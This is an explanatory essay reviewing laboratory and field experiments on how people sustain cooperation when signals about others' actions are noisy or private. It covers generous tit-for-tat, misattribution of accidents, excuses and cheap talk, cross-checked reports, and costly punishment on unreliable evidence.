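This strategy is a version of generous tit-for-tat. In its most cooperative form, a player always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates after about 63 percent of bad ones. Two such players earn 0.955 points a round. Players with the same error rate could earn only 0.906 from public signals by treating any bad signal as an alarm, so private signals need not reduce what players can earn by cooperating. But the players have no incentive to keep to the right probabilities, since both moves give them the same payoff.

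### One game under three kinds of monitoring

Aoyagi and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University with 66 subjects under perfect monitoring, 68 under public monitoring and 72 under private monitoring. Each subject took part in only one condition. Cooperating earned 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, while defecting earned 54 and 16. Under perfect monitoring, a lottery made earnings as uncertain as in the other conditions, so that any difference between groups would come from what subjects knew. The researchers also matched game lengths across conditions. After each game, all subjects saw the full record of both players' choices and signals.

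The table gives the results from the 2015 working paper. The cooperation rates and the share of matching moves come from the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
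| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a bad signal | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |
| Average complexity of strategies | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

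Subjects with private signals cooperated as often as subjects with perfect monitoring, who saw every move. Their first-round cooperation was also far higher than earlier experiments would suggest for a single-round game with the same payoffs. However, subjects with perfect monitoring cooperated in fewer than half of all rounds, so matching them did not take much cooperation. With these payoffs, a group's cooperation rate equals its average earnings on the scale from 0 to 1, so subjects with private signals earned about half of the 0.955 that theory allows.

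It is less clear whether sharing the signals helped. Cooperation over all rounds was 12 percentage points higher with public signals than with private ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The equally large difference between public and perfect monitoring was significant (p < 0.01), as was the difference in first-round cooperation between public and private monitoring. With only four sessions in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from sharing.

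Private signals helped partners coordinate their moves. After the first round, the two players made the same move about 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently at the same rates. Aoyagi and colleagues take this to mean that subjects had partly correct expectations about their partners' moves.

### Counting good and bad signals

Complexity in the table is the number of states a player has to keep track of. Always cooperate has one and tit-for-tat has two, while tit-for-two-tats has three because the player also has to remember a first bad signal. Strategies with three or four states made up about a third of play under perfect monitoring and more than half under each kind of noisy monitoring.

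The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring was Sum2, with an estimated share of 20 percent. A player using it keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, within limits of −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is negative. A bad signal in the first round leads to immediate defection, but once the score reaches 2, it takes three bad signals in a row to trigger defection. One good signal after the third restores cooperation. A player who is unsure whether the partner plays grim or always defect should behave similarly, since good signals early in the game make a later bad one less alarming.

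Grim-3 was the next most common cooperative strategy, at 10 percent, while 27 percent of subjects always defected. Tit-for-tat fell from 18 percent under perfect monitoring to 8 percent. Under public monitoring, the most common strategies were always cooperate, always defect and two-tits-for-two-tats.

The shares of lenient strategies are similar under public and private monitoring only because Aoyagi and colleagues, unlike Fudenberg and colleagues, do not count always cooperate as lenient. That strategy made up 20 percent of play with public signals and 3 percent with private ones. Including it raises the lenient share to 68 percent under public monitoring and 54 percent under private monitoring, compared with 36 percent under perfect monitoring.

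In the abstract of the working paper, Aoyagi and colleagues also reported less forgiveness under private than under public monitoring, but the difference in the estimated shares, 45 versus 53 percent, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They dropped this claim from the abstract of the version published in 2019 but kept the findings on complexity and leniency.

### Stronger responses to more accurate signals

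The formula for responsiveness predicts that people retaliate more when signals are noisier. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) tested this in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* by varying the accuracy of private signals. They divided 224 students in Tokyo into two equal groups. Signals were wrong 10 percent of the time in one group and 30 percent of the time in the other. Each student played five games, which averaged about 30 rounds. A player who cooperated lost 10 points and the partner gained 55, so cooperation could be an equilibrium even with the less accurate signals.

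The table compares predicted and observed responsiveness in the two experiments. The observed figures are averages over subjects.

| Experiment | Error rate | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues, perfect monitoring | 0% | 0.292 | 0.354 |
| Aoyagi and colleagues, public monitoring | 10% | 0.365 | 0.249 |
| Aoyagi and colleagues, private monitoring | 10% | 0.365 | 0.295 |
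| Kayaba and colleagues, private monitoring | 10% | 0.235 | 0.297 |
| Kayaba and colleagues, private monitoring | 30% | 0.470 | 0.247 |

In both experiments, subjects responded more than predicted to the most accurate signals and less than predicted to the others. Pooling all choices in the Tokyo experiment gives 0.365 for the accurate signals and 0.289 for the noisy ones. These figures are higher partly because habitual cooperators see more good signals and so make a disproportionate share of the choices that follow a good signal.

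Cheating was profitable when signals were noisy because subjects retaliated too weakly. Based on the pooled figures, a Tokyo subject who defected gained 10 points and could expect to lose about 6 in the next round when signals were wrong 30 percent of the time. When signals were wrong 10 percent of the time, the expected loss was nearly 16 points. This was more retaliation than was needed to deter cheating, so false alarms reduced payoffs more than necessary. Cooperation over all rounds was 85 percent with the accurate signals and 60 percent with the noisy ones. Only about 12 percent of subjects with noisy signals used uncooperative strategies, so few exploited the weak deterrence.

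It is less certain that noise reduces retaliation. In the Tokyo experiment, the difference between the two groups was significant in the pooled data (p = 0.023) but only marginally so in the averages over subjects (p = 0.079). Kayaba and colleagues concluded in a 2017 version of their paper that subjects tend to retaliate more when accuracy is high, but in the article published in 2020 they say only that subjects with low accuracy do not tend to retaliate more. The New York results also depend on which rounds the researchers include. In the second round alone, responsiveness was lowest under perfect monitoring, as the theory predicts, although the differences were not significant.

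The theory may fail because it assumes that players react only to the latest signal, and many subjects did not. Aoyagi and colleagues also suggest that people have a stronger incentive to react when their partner's intention is clearer.

### Waiting for more evidence or forgiving at random

Researchers disagree about how people forgive bad signals. Aoyagi and colleagues, like Fudenberg and colleagues, emphasize strategies in which players wait for further bad signals before retaliating. Kayaba and colleagues argue that most of their subjects reacted to single signals but forgave some bad ones at random.

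Their conclusion depends partly on the strategies they considered. Aoyagi and colleagues included no randomizing strategies, whereas Kayaba and colleagues included 45 versions of generous tit-for-tat, counting special cases such as always cooperate. The versions that respond to signals made up 53 percent of play with accurate signals and 59 percent with noisy ones. Strategies that wait for two or three bad signals made up 38 and 21 percent, respectively.

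The difference between the two families was not significant with accurate signals (p = 0.26) and only marginally significant with noisy ones (p = 0.097). Kayaba and colleagues also divided 112 subjects in each group among more than 60 candidate strategies, so their data can't settle the question. The answer matters for deterrence because a partner can exploit a player who predictably waits for a second bad signal, but can't plan around random forgiveness.

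In both families, some people still often overlook a single bad signal. The evidence also consistently shows that noisier signals do not make people wait longer. In Tokyo, the share of strategies that wait fell from 38 to 21 percent as the error rate rose, although theory suggests that players with poor signals should rely on longer records. Leniency declined similarly in the Harvard experiment when the error rate doubled.

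### What a shared signal adds

With a shared signal, players can see how they appear to their partners, so a player whose defection went unnoticed can return to cooperation. This may be why subjects in New York who had just defected and then saw a good signal about their partner resumed cooperating 47 percent of the time under public monitoring, compared with 35 percent under private monitoring.

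The benefit seems to depend on how much cooperation is worth. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, compared perfect, public and private monitoring with several sets of payoffs. Subjects were more likely to cooperate under public signals than under private ones only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was low. In those games, their strategies were also more lenient and more forgiving under public signals. This could explain why sharing had no clear effect on overall cooperation in New York, where the ratio was 3.8.

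A possible reason is that players must punish bad signals more often to sustain cooperation when it is worth less, and a partner who has not seen those signals is more likely to mistake the punishment for an attack. The required responsiveness equals 1/(δ(1 − 2ε)) divided by the benefit-to-cost ratio. With δ at 0.9 and an error rate ε of 10 percent, it is 0.37 at a ratio of 3.8 and 0.69 at a ratio of 2.

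People may also make up for poor information by being more lenient, which would hide the value of better information. Bao and colleagues found that many subjects used the correlation between signals when it could help sustain cooperation. But they cooperated no more than subjects with independent signals, who were more lenient.

Older evidence on secret price cuts is less encouraging. In *Collusion with secret price cuts*, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) tested Stigler's argument about secret discounts. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, the experimenters occasionally altered the payoffs that subjects saw, and subjects colluded less when they were not told about the changes afterward. With imperfect information, subjects mostly settled on the outcome of a single-round game and did not try to discipline each other. With perfect information, they punished undercutting, which sometimes led to successful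 collusion.

List and Price's *Conspiracies and secret price discounts in the marketplace* reports field experiments in an existing market. When sellers received imperfect signals of each other's prices, outcomes fell between those of a competitive market and those of a cartel with full information.

These results conflict with the finding in New York that subjects with private signals cooperated as much as those who saw every move. One possible reason is that Aoyagi and colleagues showed their subjects after every game which bad signals had been false and how their partners had responded. Over a session of 9 to 19 games, subjects could learn that overlooking a bad signal was often worthwhile. Firms that suspect each other of secret discounts seldom get such feedback and may never learn which suspicions were wrong.

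## Why people read noise as selfishness, and what generosity does

Game theorists treat a bad signal as evidence of what the partner did, but people also treat it as evidence of the partner's character. If a colleague misses a deadline because a server failed, others may decide that she does not care about the project and do less for her next time. Psychologists call it misattribution when people attribute a chance outcome to someone's character.

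Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give several reasons why people read noise as selfishness. People look for explanations mainly when a result hurts them. They usually expect to be treated well, so a bad result stands out. They also tend to attribute other people's behavior to traits and overlook circumstances. These reasons apply mostly to negative noise, which makes a move less generous than the player intended. Positive noise makes a move more generous than intended, and few people look for the cause of a pleasant surprise.

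Missing information has a similar effect. In *Beyond the information given*, Vuolevi and Van Lange (2010) had participants watch another person roll two dice and give them one, but showed them the number on only one die. Suppose a participant receives a 3. The hidden die averages 3.5 if the other person chooses without regard to the numbers, and about 4.7 if they always keep the higher die. Vuolevi and Van Lange argue that people fill such gaps by assuming self-interest.

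People judge others better when they can see the intention. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), outside judges watched computer players choose between cheap dice with poor odds and expensive dice with good odds. The judges' ratings of responsibility depended on both the choice and the roll, but most judges focused on the choice. Unlike these judges, a player in a noisy dilemma has money at stake and sees only the result, not the choice behind it.

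### Exchanging coins with a programmed partner

Van Lange and colleagues tested the effect of noise with a game in which two players repeatedly give each other coins. In each exchange, each player has 10 coins and can give away any number of them. A coin is worth half a guilder to its original owner and a full guilder to the other player, so two players earn 5 guilders each if they keep everything and 10 each if they give everything. The money was hypothetical, but participants believed higher earnings would improve their chances of winning a book voucher.

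The partner was a computer program whose response times varied to make it seem human. It gave 6 coins in the first round. After that, the strict version played tit-for-tat, giving exactly as many coins as it had just received. The generous version gave one more than it had received, up to the limit of 10.

In the noise conditions, the computer took 2 coins off the intended gift in 8 of the 53 exchanges. The experimenters warned participants that this would happen occasionally. The giver learned when a gift had been reduced, but the recipient did not. The analysis included 184 of the 205 participants, about 23 for each combination of partner and noise condition. The table gives the average number of coins participants meant to give and their rating of the partner on traits such as kind, forgiving, selfish and greedy, where higher numbers mean a better impression.

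| Whose gifts noise reduced | Coins, strict partner | Coins, generous partner | Impression, strict partner | Impression, generous partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.63 | 6.77 | 5.04 | 5.74 |
| Both players' | 5.15 | 6.81 | 3.76 | 5.57 |
| Only the participant's | 5.47 | 6.57 | 4.36 | 5.92 |
| Only the partner's | 4.60 | 6.30 | 4.34 | 5.33 |

With the strict partner, noise lowered gifts by an average of 2.6 coins, a little over one standard deviation, and ratings by 0.9 standard deviations. With the generous partner, it had no significant effect on either. When there was noise, participants gave the generous partner 1.5 coins more than the strict one, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect of noise already differed significantly between the two partnerships in the third block of six exchanges, after only two accidents.

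In an earlier, unpublished experiment with up to 4 coins per gift, Van Lange and colleagues mixed four negative accidents with four positive ones. Noise again reduced cooperation only with the strict partner. But under noise the generous partner did not receive significantly more than the strict one, perhaps because the positive accidents also helped to repair relations. Because the experiment combined both kinds of noise, it can't isolate the effect of positive noise.

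### Delivering parcels

In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009) replaced the coins with a task that took some effort. Participants and a programmed partner took turns delivering each other's parcels across a map of a city. A delivery took between 5 and 25 seconds. Each second earned the deliverer €0.60 and cost the sender €1.40, so a selfish deliverer would deliver slowly. The noise came from roadblocks that delayed the partner by 7 seconds. Participants knew that roadblocks could cause delays, but not which deliveries they had delayed.

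The first experiment had 204 participants and eight trials. One partner always aimed to deliver in 9 seconds, another always aimed for 22, and a third played tit-for-tat by copying the participant's last delivery time. The table shows trust in the partner, on a scale from 1 to 7, and cooperation, measured as the seconds left when the participant delivered.

| Partner | Trust with 0, 2 and 4 delays | Cooperation with 0, 2 and 4 delays |
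|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 4.03, 4.25, 3.44 | 12.8, 13.8, 10.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.98, 3.27, 2.63 | 13.6, 11.7, 9.4 |
| Always uncooperative | 2.64, 2.00, 2.10 | 6.4, 6.2, 8.7 |

Averaged over the two noise levels, delays lowered trust in the tit-for-tat partner by about one standard deviation and cooperation with it by 0.6. They had no significant effect on trust in the cooperative partner or on cooperation with it.

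The second experiment had 122 participants and delays in three of nine trials. It compared a tit-for-tat partner with a generous one, which delivered 4 seconds faster than the participant just had, and a stingy one, which delivered 4 seconds slower. Delays again reduced trust in the tit-for-tat partner by about one standard deviation, from 4.17 to 3.18, while trust in the generous partner fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.22.

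The results for cooperation were weaker. Delays reduced average cooperation by 1.6 seconds with tit-for-tat and by 2.0 seconds with the generous partner, so generosity did not protect the average. In the noisy condition, however, participants became more cooperative over the nine trials with the generous partner but not with the other two. Klapwijk and Van Lange had predicted such a difference because participants need time to notice that a partner is generous. A longer game would show whether the improvement lasts.

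### Ending feuds or preserving a good impression

Generosity could help in two ways. One is mechanical and doesn't require the partners to think well of each other. Suppose a participant always returns what the partner last gave. If the partner is strict, an accident that removes 2 coins lowers the pair's total for good, but a generous partner raises the total by 1 coin per exchange, making up the loss in two exchanges. In 1993 the sociologist Peter Kollock had tested the strategy of giving one more than one receives in computer simulations. Van Lange and colleagues point out that their results closely match his, although computer programs form no impressions. In both parcel experiments, almost 60 percent of participants did reciprocate closely, staying within 4 seconds of their partner's level of cooperation on average.

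The other explanation is psychological. A partner who regularly gives a little extra seems well-meaning, so a bad result looks more like an accident. Kollock also wrote about relaxed accounting, in which partners stop keeping exact track of who owes what. Klapwijk and Van Lange suggest that generosity encourages this attitude but did not measure it.

When noise affected only the participant's gifts in the coin experiment, the mechanical explanation could account for the harm. Participants knew that the partner's gifts always arrived as intended, so they could not mistake an accident for stinginess. They still gave the strict partner 2.2 fewer coins than they did without noise. The strict partner had responded to each accident by giving less, which was enough to start a feud. Participants also rated this partner less favorably than without noise, perhaps because they resented retaliation for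 something they had not meant to do.

The always uncooperative partner in the parcel experiment never responded to what the participant did, so an accident could not start a feud. Deliveries stopped at 25 seconds, so a roadblock could add only 3 seconds to this partner's usual 22, but delays still lowered trust in it by about 0.6 standard deviations. Delays did not significantly lower trust in the cooperative partner, although they lasted the full 7 seconds. This fits the idea that people interpret an accident in line with the impression they already have. However, participants who trusted the uncooperative partner less did not cooperate with it less, so the result does not show that the impression determines how people act.

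Van Lange and colleagues tested that link statistically. Once they controlled for participants' impressions of the partner, the overall difference in cooperation between the strict and generous partners was no longer significant, while the protection that generosity gave against noise was weaker but still significant. But they measured impressions only after the last exchange, and someone who has just received many coins is likely to call the partner generous. The good impression may therefore be a result of successful cooperation as well as a cause. Klapwijk and Van Lange, who also measured trust at the end, acknowledge the same limitation.

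An experimenter can separate the explanations only by changing people's impression of a partner while keeping the partner's moves the same. Messages can do this, because a partner can apologize without giving up any coins. Experimenters can also compare individuals with groups, since people tend to be more suspicious of groups. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) found that noise harmed cooperation more between representatives of groups than between individuals. Participants who thought the other player meant well coped better with noise, but group representatives were less likely to think so. This supports the psychological explanation, although representatives may also cooperate less because they feel obliged to protect their group's interests, whatever they think of the other side.

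*The benefits of empathy* also reports that negative noise does harm, and it proposes empathy as a motive for doing a little more than the partner has done. But Van Lange co-wrote the coin, parcel and group experiments, so they are not independent replications.

### Who gains from generosity

These experiments measure the benefits of generosity better than its risks because the programmed partner follows a fixed rule. It can't test how much a participant will tolerate, or cheat and pass it off as noise, so no participant was exploited for giving it the benefit of the doubt.

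But participants could exploit the program, so its earnings give some idea of what generosity costs. In the coin experiment, the generous partner earned 7.97 guilders per exchange and the strict one 7.86, a difference that was not significant. The participants earned about 8.80 with the generous partner and 7.72 with the strict one, so nearly all the gain from generosity went to the person who received it. Judging by the average gifts, the generous partner earned about 0.3 guilders more than the strict one when there was noise, but about 0.6 less when there was none. A player who is unsure how much noise there is can't tell whether generosity will raise or lower their own earnings.

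The parcel experiments allow the same kind of calculation. The next table gives each partner's approximate earnings per trial in the first experiment, based on average delivery times and including earnings during delays.

| Partner | No delays | 2 delays in 8 trials | 4 delays in 8 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | €23 | €26 | €22 |
| Tit-for-tat | €26 | €26 | €25 |
| Always uncooperative | €22 | €22 | €26 |

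Each figure comes from only about 23 participants, so differences of €2 or €3 could easily be due to chance. The cooperative partner was trusted more but did not earn the most. It delivered in 9 seconds, while participants took about 13 on average to deliver its parcels. In the second experiment, the generous, strict and stingy partners would all have earned about €25 or €26, with or without noise.

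The uncooperative partner's good result with frequent delays is consistent with Kollock's simulations. Van Lange and colleagues report that in those simulations, giving slightly less than one receives worked better than strict reciprocity or generosity when noise affected at least half of all moves. Accidents are then so common that a small act of generosity no longer signals good intentions. Van Lange and colleagues also expect generosity to fail among people who mainly want to do better than their partner, and they consider it risky between groups, where such competitive motives are often strong.

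## Messages and information about intentions

The programmed partner in the coin experiment could not explain that an accident had reduced its gift. People can usually explain themselves, but a cheat can give the same excuse as someone who was unlucky. Researchers have studied what happens when players see what their partner intended, when they can send messages that nobody checks, and when they can tell each other which signals they received.

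### Showing players what their partner intended

*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) repeated the Harvard experiment with one change. After each round, subjects saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. The error rate was 1/8 and δ was 7/8, as before.

In theory, players who can see intentions should ignore outcomes. Accidents still lose players points but need not set off punishment, so cooperation is an equilibrium under the same condition as in a game without noise. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, that condition is δ ≥ 2/3. If intentions are hidden, always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio.

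| Ratio | Condition | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No errors | 73% | 49% | 15% |
| 1.5 | Errors, intentions shown | 75% | 60% | 28% |
| 1.5 | Errors, intentions hidden | 54% | 32% | 29% |
| 4 | No errors | 83% | 78% | 42% |
| 4 | Errors, intentions shown | 86% | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | Errors, intentions hidden | 76% | 59% | 66% |

Showing intentions significantly raised cooperation over all rounds at both ratios, to roughly the same level as in games without errors, or higher. However, only 84 subjects played with visible intentions, and the groups with hidden intentions came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not assign subjects to all conditions at the same time.

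When a partner's intention and outcome differed, subjects' next move matched the intention 82 percent of the time. An estimated 77 percent of subjects at the lower ratio and 69 percent at the higher one used strategies that ignored outcomes. Most of the others considered both intentions and outcomes. At the lower ratio, 15 percent used a strategy that treated an accidental defection like a deliberate one. Rand and colleagues suggest that these subjects disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. At the higher ratio, 19 percent forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident.

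Subjects also used simpler strategies when intentions were visible. The share of cooperative strategies that depended on at most the previous round was 43 percent with hidden intentions and, with visible intentions, 74 percent at the lower ratio and 81 percent at the higher one. This suggests that many people who wait for a second or third defection before retaliating are trying to work out what their partner meant.

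Seeing intentions made it easier for subjects to learn that cooperation was profitable. First-round cooperation rose with experience when intentions were visible, but not when they were hidden. At the lower ratio, always defecting was the most profitable strategy when intentions were hidden. When they were visible, it earned an expected 4.1 points a game, compared with 5.5 for a version of tit-for-tat that copied the partner's intended move.

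The wording of the instructions may have contributed to these results. In an online follow-up with 96 people, participants rated a bad outcome as less intentional when the instructions described it as an error (an average of 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when the instructions described it as the result of a lottery (3.33).

### Letting players say what they intended

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see intentions directly and must rely on what others tell them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether such statements help. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played with the same δ and error rate as the Harvard subjects. In half of the sessions, each player had to send a message with every move, saying either that they had chosen to cooperate or that they had chosen to defect. The partner saw the message and the move the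 computer had carried out.

Economists call such messages cheap talk because they do not directly affect anyone's payoff. In this game, they do not change the set of equilibria in non-random strategies. They can still matter if enough people dislike lying and expect others to dislike it too.

In the table, an excuse is a message that claims cooperation when the sender defected. The last three rows show how often players responded by cooperating and saying so.

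| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation, without and with messages | 39%, 28% | 47%, 60% |
| Cooperation in all rounds, without and with messages | 25%, 21% | 33%, 44% |
| Messages that matched the intended move | 68% | 78% |
| Intended defections that the player admitted | 60% | 61% |
| Excuses that were true | 8% | 24% |
| Cooperation after an excuse, if the partner had cooperated the round before | 31% | 52% |
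| Cooperation after a second excuse in a row | 7% | 16% |
| Cooperation after an admitted defection, if the partner had cooperated the round before | 14% | 29% |

Messages increased cooperation at the higher ratio, both in the first round (p = 0.044) and overall (p = 0.012). At the lower ratio, first-round cooperation fell with messages, although the evidence is marginal (p = 0.063), and the small decline over all rounds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

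Most messages were honest, but more than 90 percent of participants lied at least once. Nearly every lie was a defector's claim to have cooperated. The first time players defected in a game, they admitted it in slightly under half of cases. They admitted later defections more often, especially after their partner had admitted defecting. Arechar and colleagues suggest that many of these later defections were punishments, which a player has no reason to hide.

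Players gave some weight to excuses, as the last three rows of the table show. They were more likely to forgive a partner who claimed an accident than one who admitted defecting, but a second excuse in a row rarely worked. When a partner's message and move differed, players' next move matched the message only 34 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for intentions they could see for themselves.

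At a ratio of 1.5, seeing a partner's intentions raised cooperation from 32 to 60 percent at Harvard, while receiving messages about them had no effect in Nottingham. The comparison is rough because the Nottingham participants were less cooperative to begin with. At a ratio of 2 and without messages, 47 percent of them opened with cooperation, compared with 75 percent at Harvard. Still, Arechar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If cooperation is not an equilibrium, players expect their partner to defect and have little reason to believe a message promising cooperation.

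Earnings fit this explanation. At the lower ratio, players whose choices best matched a strategy of always defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.39 points a round, the most of any strategy. Those who always defected and admitted it earned 0.26. At the higher ratio, cooperative players earned an average of 0.91 points and uncooperative ones 0.84. Even there, constant liars earned about as much as cooperative players, but only 6 percent of participants used that strategy. If more people had discovered how much lying earned, excuses would probably have lost much of their effect.

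### Talking before and during the game

Players who can talk freely can make plans and compare what they have seen, as well as offer excuses. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) compared games with no chat, a chat before the first round, and a chat before every round, each under perfect, public and private monitoring. According to the paper's 2018 version, the experiment had 458 participants in Konstanz, an error rate of 10 percent and a δ of 0.8. The opening chat lasted two minutes and each later one 40 seconds.

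The researchers chose payoffs that made cooperation risky. Under perfect monitoring, it was worth trying only if a player saw at least a 40 percent chance that the partner was playing grim rather than always defect. With noisy signals, the required chance was about 76 percent. An opening chat can give players this confidence, and it led to much more cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring.

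After an opening chat, cooperation stayed high under perfect monitoring without further talk. With noisy signals, it declined much faster after an opening chat alone than when players could talk before every round. Agreeing to cooperate does not settle how to respond to a bad signal, and few pairs can plan for every such case in two minutes.

In theory, the reasons to expect regular talk to help differ between public and private monitoring. When signals are public, players already share the evidence, so talk adds no new equilibria. It could even do harm by making it easier for players to agree to call off punishment, which would weaken deterrence. Dvorak and Fehrler found no such harm. Talk made players more lenient and more forgiving, but cooperation remained high.

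When signals are private, players can create a shared record by reporting what they saw. But a player might lie about a partner's signal if lying were profitable. One solution is a punishment that hurts the partner without affecting the reporting player's payoff, which leaves that player with no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. In an experiment that let subjects chat freely, many reported their private signals truthfully. Because the chat was unrestricted, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement in cooperation came from these reports and how much from planning or goodwill.

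### Checking one report against another

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) describes a way to give players a positive reason to tell the truth. The method requires private signals that match more closely when both players cooperate.

Suppose two inspectors examine the same series of bridges, half of which are unsafe. An inspector who works is right 99 percent of the time, while one who shirks has to guess. Their verdicts differ about 2 percent of the time if both work and half the time if either shirks. Each inspector's verdicts are evenly split between safe and unsafe whatever the other does, so neither can tell from their own verdicts whether the other is shirking, and without communication both shirk.

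Suppose the inspectors announce their verdicts after each inspection. They keep working as long as the announcements agree and stop for good after the first disagreement. An inspector who has worked has good reason to tell the truth, because announcing the opposite verdict raises the chance of disagreement from 2 to 98 percent. If an inspector has shirked, that chance is 50 percent whatever they announce.

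In the example given by Awaya and Krishna, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate, 3 for cheating on a cooperator and 0 if both defect. If signals differ with probability m when both cooperate, each player's average payoff under this rule is

v = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δm)

With δ at 0.9 and m at 2 percent, v is about 1.7. If the players instead use the smallest effective punishment given by the formula, ending cooperation after only about 12 percent of disagreements, v rises to 1.96.

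The direction of the correlation is essential, because talk would be useless if signals matched more closely when both players cheated. A cheat could then report the result of a coin toss and produce the same pattern of agreement as an honest player. Awaya and Krishna acknowledge Sugaya's proof that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without communication in very general settings. They show that, for a given level of patience, communication can be necessary when private signals are poor.

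Bao and colleagues tested whether people can use this kind of correlation. They made the signals public, as if both players had already reported them truthfully. Each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals were always identical if both players had made the same move and independent if they had not. Different signals therefore meant that exactly one player had defected, and when exactly one had, the signals differed 68 percent of the time. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent. With δ at 0.8, full cooperation was an equilibrium only in the first treatment. Pairs in both treatments could chat before the first round.

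An estimated 56 percent of subjects with correlated signals used strategies that punished a mismatch, mostly by defecting forever. Yet subjects with correlated signals cooperated 78 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those with independent signals. Cooperation fell faster with correlated signals, by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 with independent signals.

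The main difference was in leniency. When players had cooperated and then saw a good signal about their own move but a bad one about their partner's, they cooperated in the next round 79 percent of the time with independent signals. They did so only 33 percent of the time with correlated signals, where this combination proved that the partner had defected. Because some subjects did defect, the better evidence led to more punishment. With independent signals, an estimated 76 percent of subjects always cooperated. Bao and colleagues suggest that the opening chat may have created goodwill.

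Neither experiment tests the full mechanism. The subjects in Bao and colleagues' experiment could not lie about their signals. In the Konstanz experiment, the players who reported private signals to each other had independent signals, which do not allow such checks.

### When an excuse carries information

An excuse is weaker evidence of an accident the more often deliberate defectors give it too. Let a be the probability that a player who defected by accident claims to have cooperated, and b the probability that a deliberate defector makes the same claim. Hearing the claim multiplies by a/b the odds that the defection was an accident.

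In the Nottingham games, players who had meant to cooperate almost always said so, while deliberate defectors claimed to have cooperated about 40 percent of the time. An excuse was therefore about 2.5 times as likely after an accidental defection as after a deliberate one. Hearing an excuse raised the probability that a defection was accidental from about 10 percent to 24 percent at the higher benefit-to-cost ratio, and from about 4 percent to 8 percent at the lower one. Excuses were informative in both games, but most were false because deliberate defections greatly outnumbered accidents.

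If cheats always claim to have cooperated, a/b is 1 and an excuse carries no information. The same is true of a developer's denial that it has resumed training if a developer that had resumed would issue the same denial. The player can then judge only by the partner's record. Suppose a player is 95 percent sure that the partner always tries to cooperate, and the only alternative is a partner who always defects and lies about it. At an error rate of 1/8, one observed defection lowers this confidence to 73 percent, and a second in a row lowers it to 28 percent. It is therefore sensible to accept one excuse but not two, as many Nottingham players did, even if the excuses carry no information.

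An excuse is more informative if cheats dislike lying or if someone can check what they say. In the inspectors' case, matching verdicts only roughly double the odds that both did the work, because a guess is right half the time. A mismatch reduces those odds by a factor of about 25.

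## Punishing group members on unreliable evidence

In the games discussed so far, players could respond to a suspected defection only by cooperating less. In a group of three or more, that response also hurts members who have done nothing wrong. With costly punishment, a player instead pays to reduce one particular member's earnings. If the evidence is wrong, the player punishes someone who contributed.

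Economists study costly punishment with the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) uses a version in which three players each receive 20 points a round and either keep or contribute all of them. Each contribution gives every member 10 points. Each player earns 30 points if all three contribute and 20 if nobody does. A free rider who keeps the 20 points while the other two contribute earns 40 and leaves them with 20 each. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own earnings by 10 points, whatever the others do.

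When everyone sees contributions perfectly, the option to punish raises contributions. It can also raise average earnings in games of about 50 rounds, but in short games the cost of punishing tends to outweigh the benefit.

### What a 10 percent error does to punishment

Ambrus and Greiner had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in fixed groups. In half the conditions, each contributor had a 10 percent chance of appearing as a free rider in the record shown to all members. A free rider never appeared as a contributor. The students knew these chances, and a false record did not change the payoff from the contribution.

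In some groups, players could not punish each other. In the others, each player could spend up to 5 points a round punishing each of the other two. Under standard punishment, each point spent took 3 points from the target, up to what the target had earned that round. Under severe punishment, each point spent took 6, with no such limit. The table gives averages per player per round, with earnings net of all punishment.

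| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, false records possible | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, false records possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Standard | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Severe | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Average earnings rose with the severity of punishment when records were accurate, but followed a U-shape when they were false. With false records, standard punishment raised contributions enough to add 2.8 points to each player's earnings, but each player lost 5.7 points by punishing and being punished. Severe punishment added 6.0 points and took away 4.5, which brought earnings back to roughly the level without punishment.

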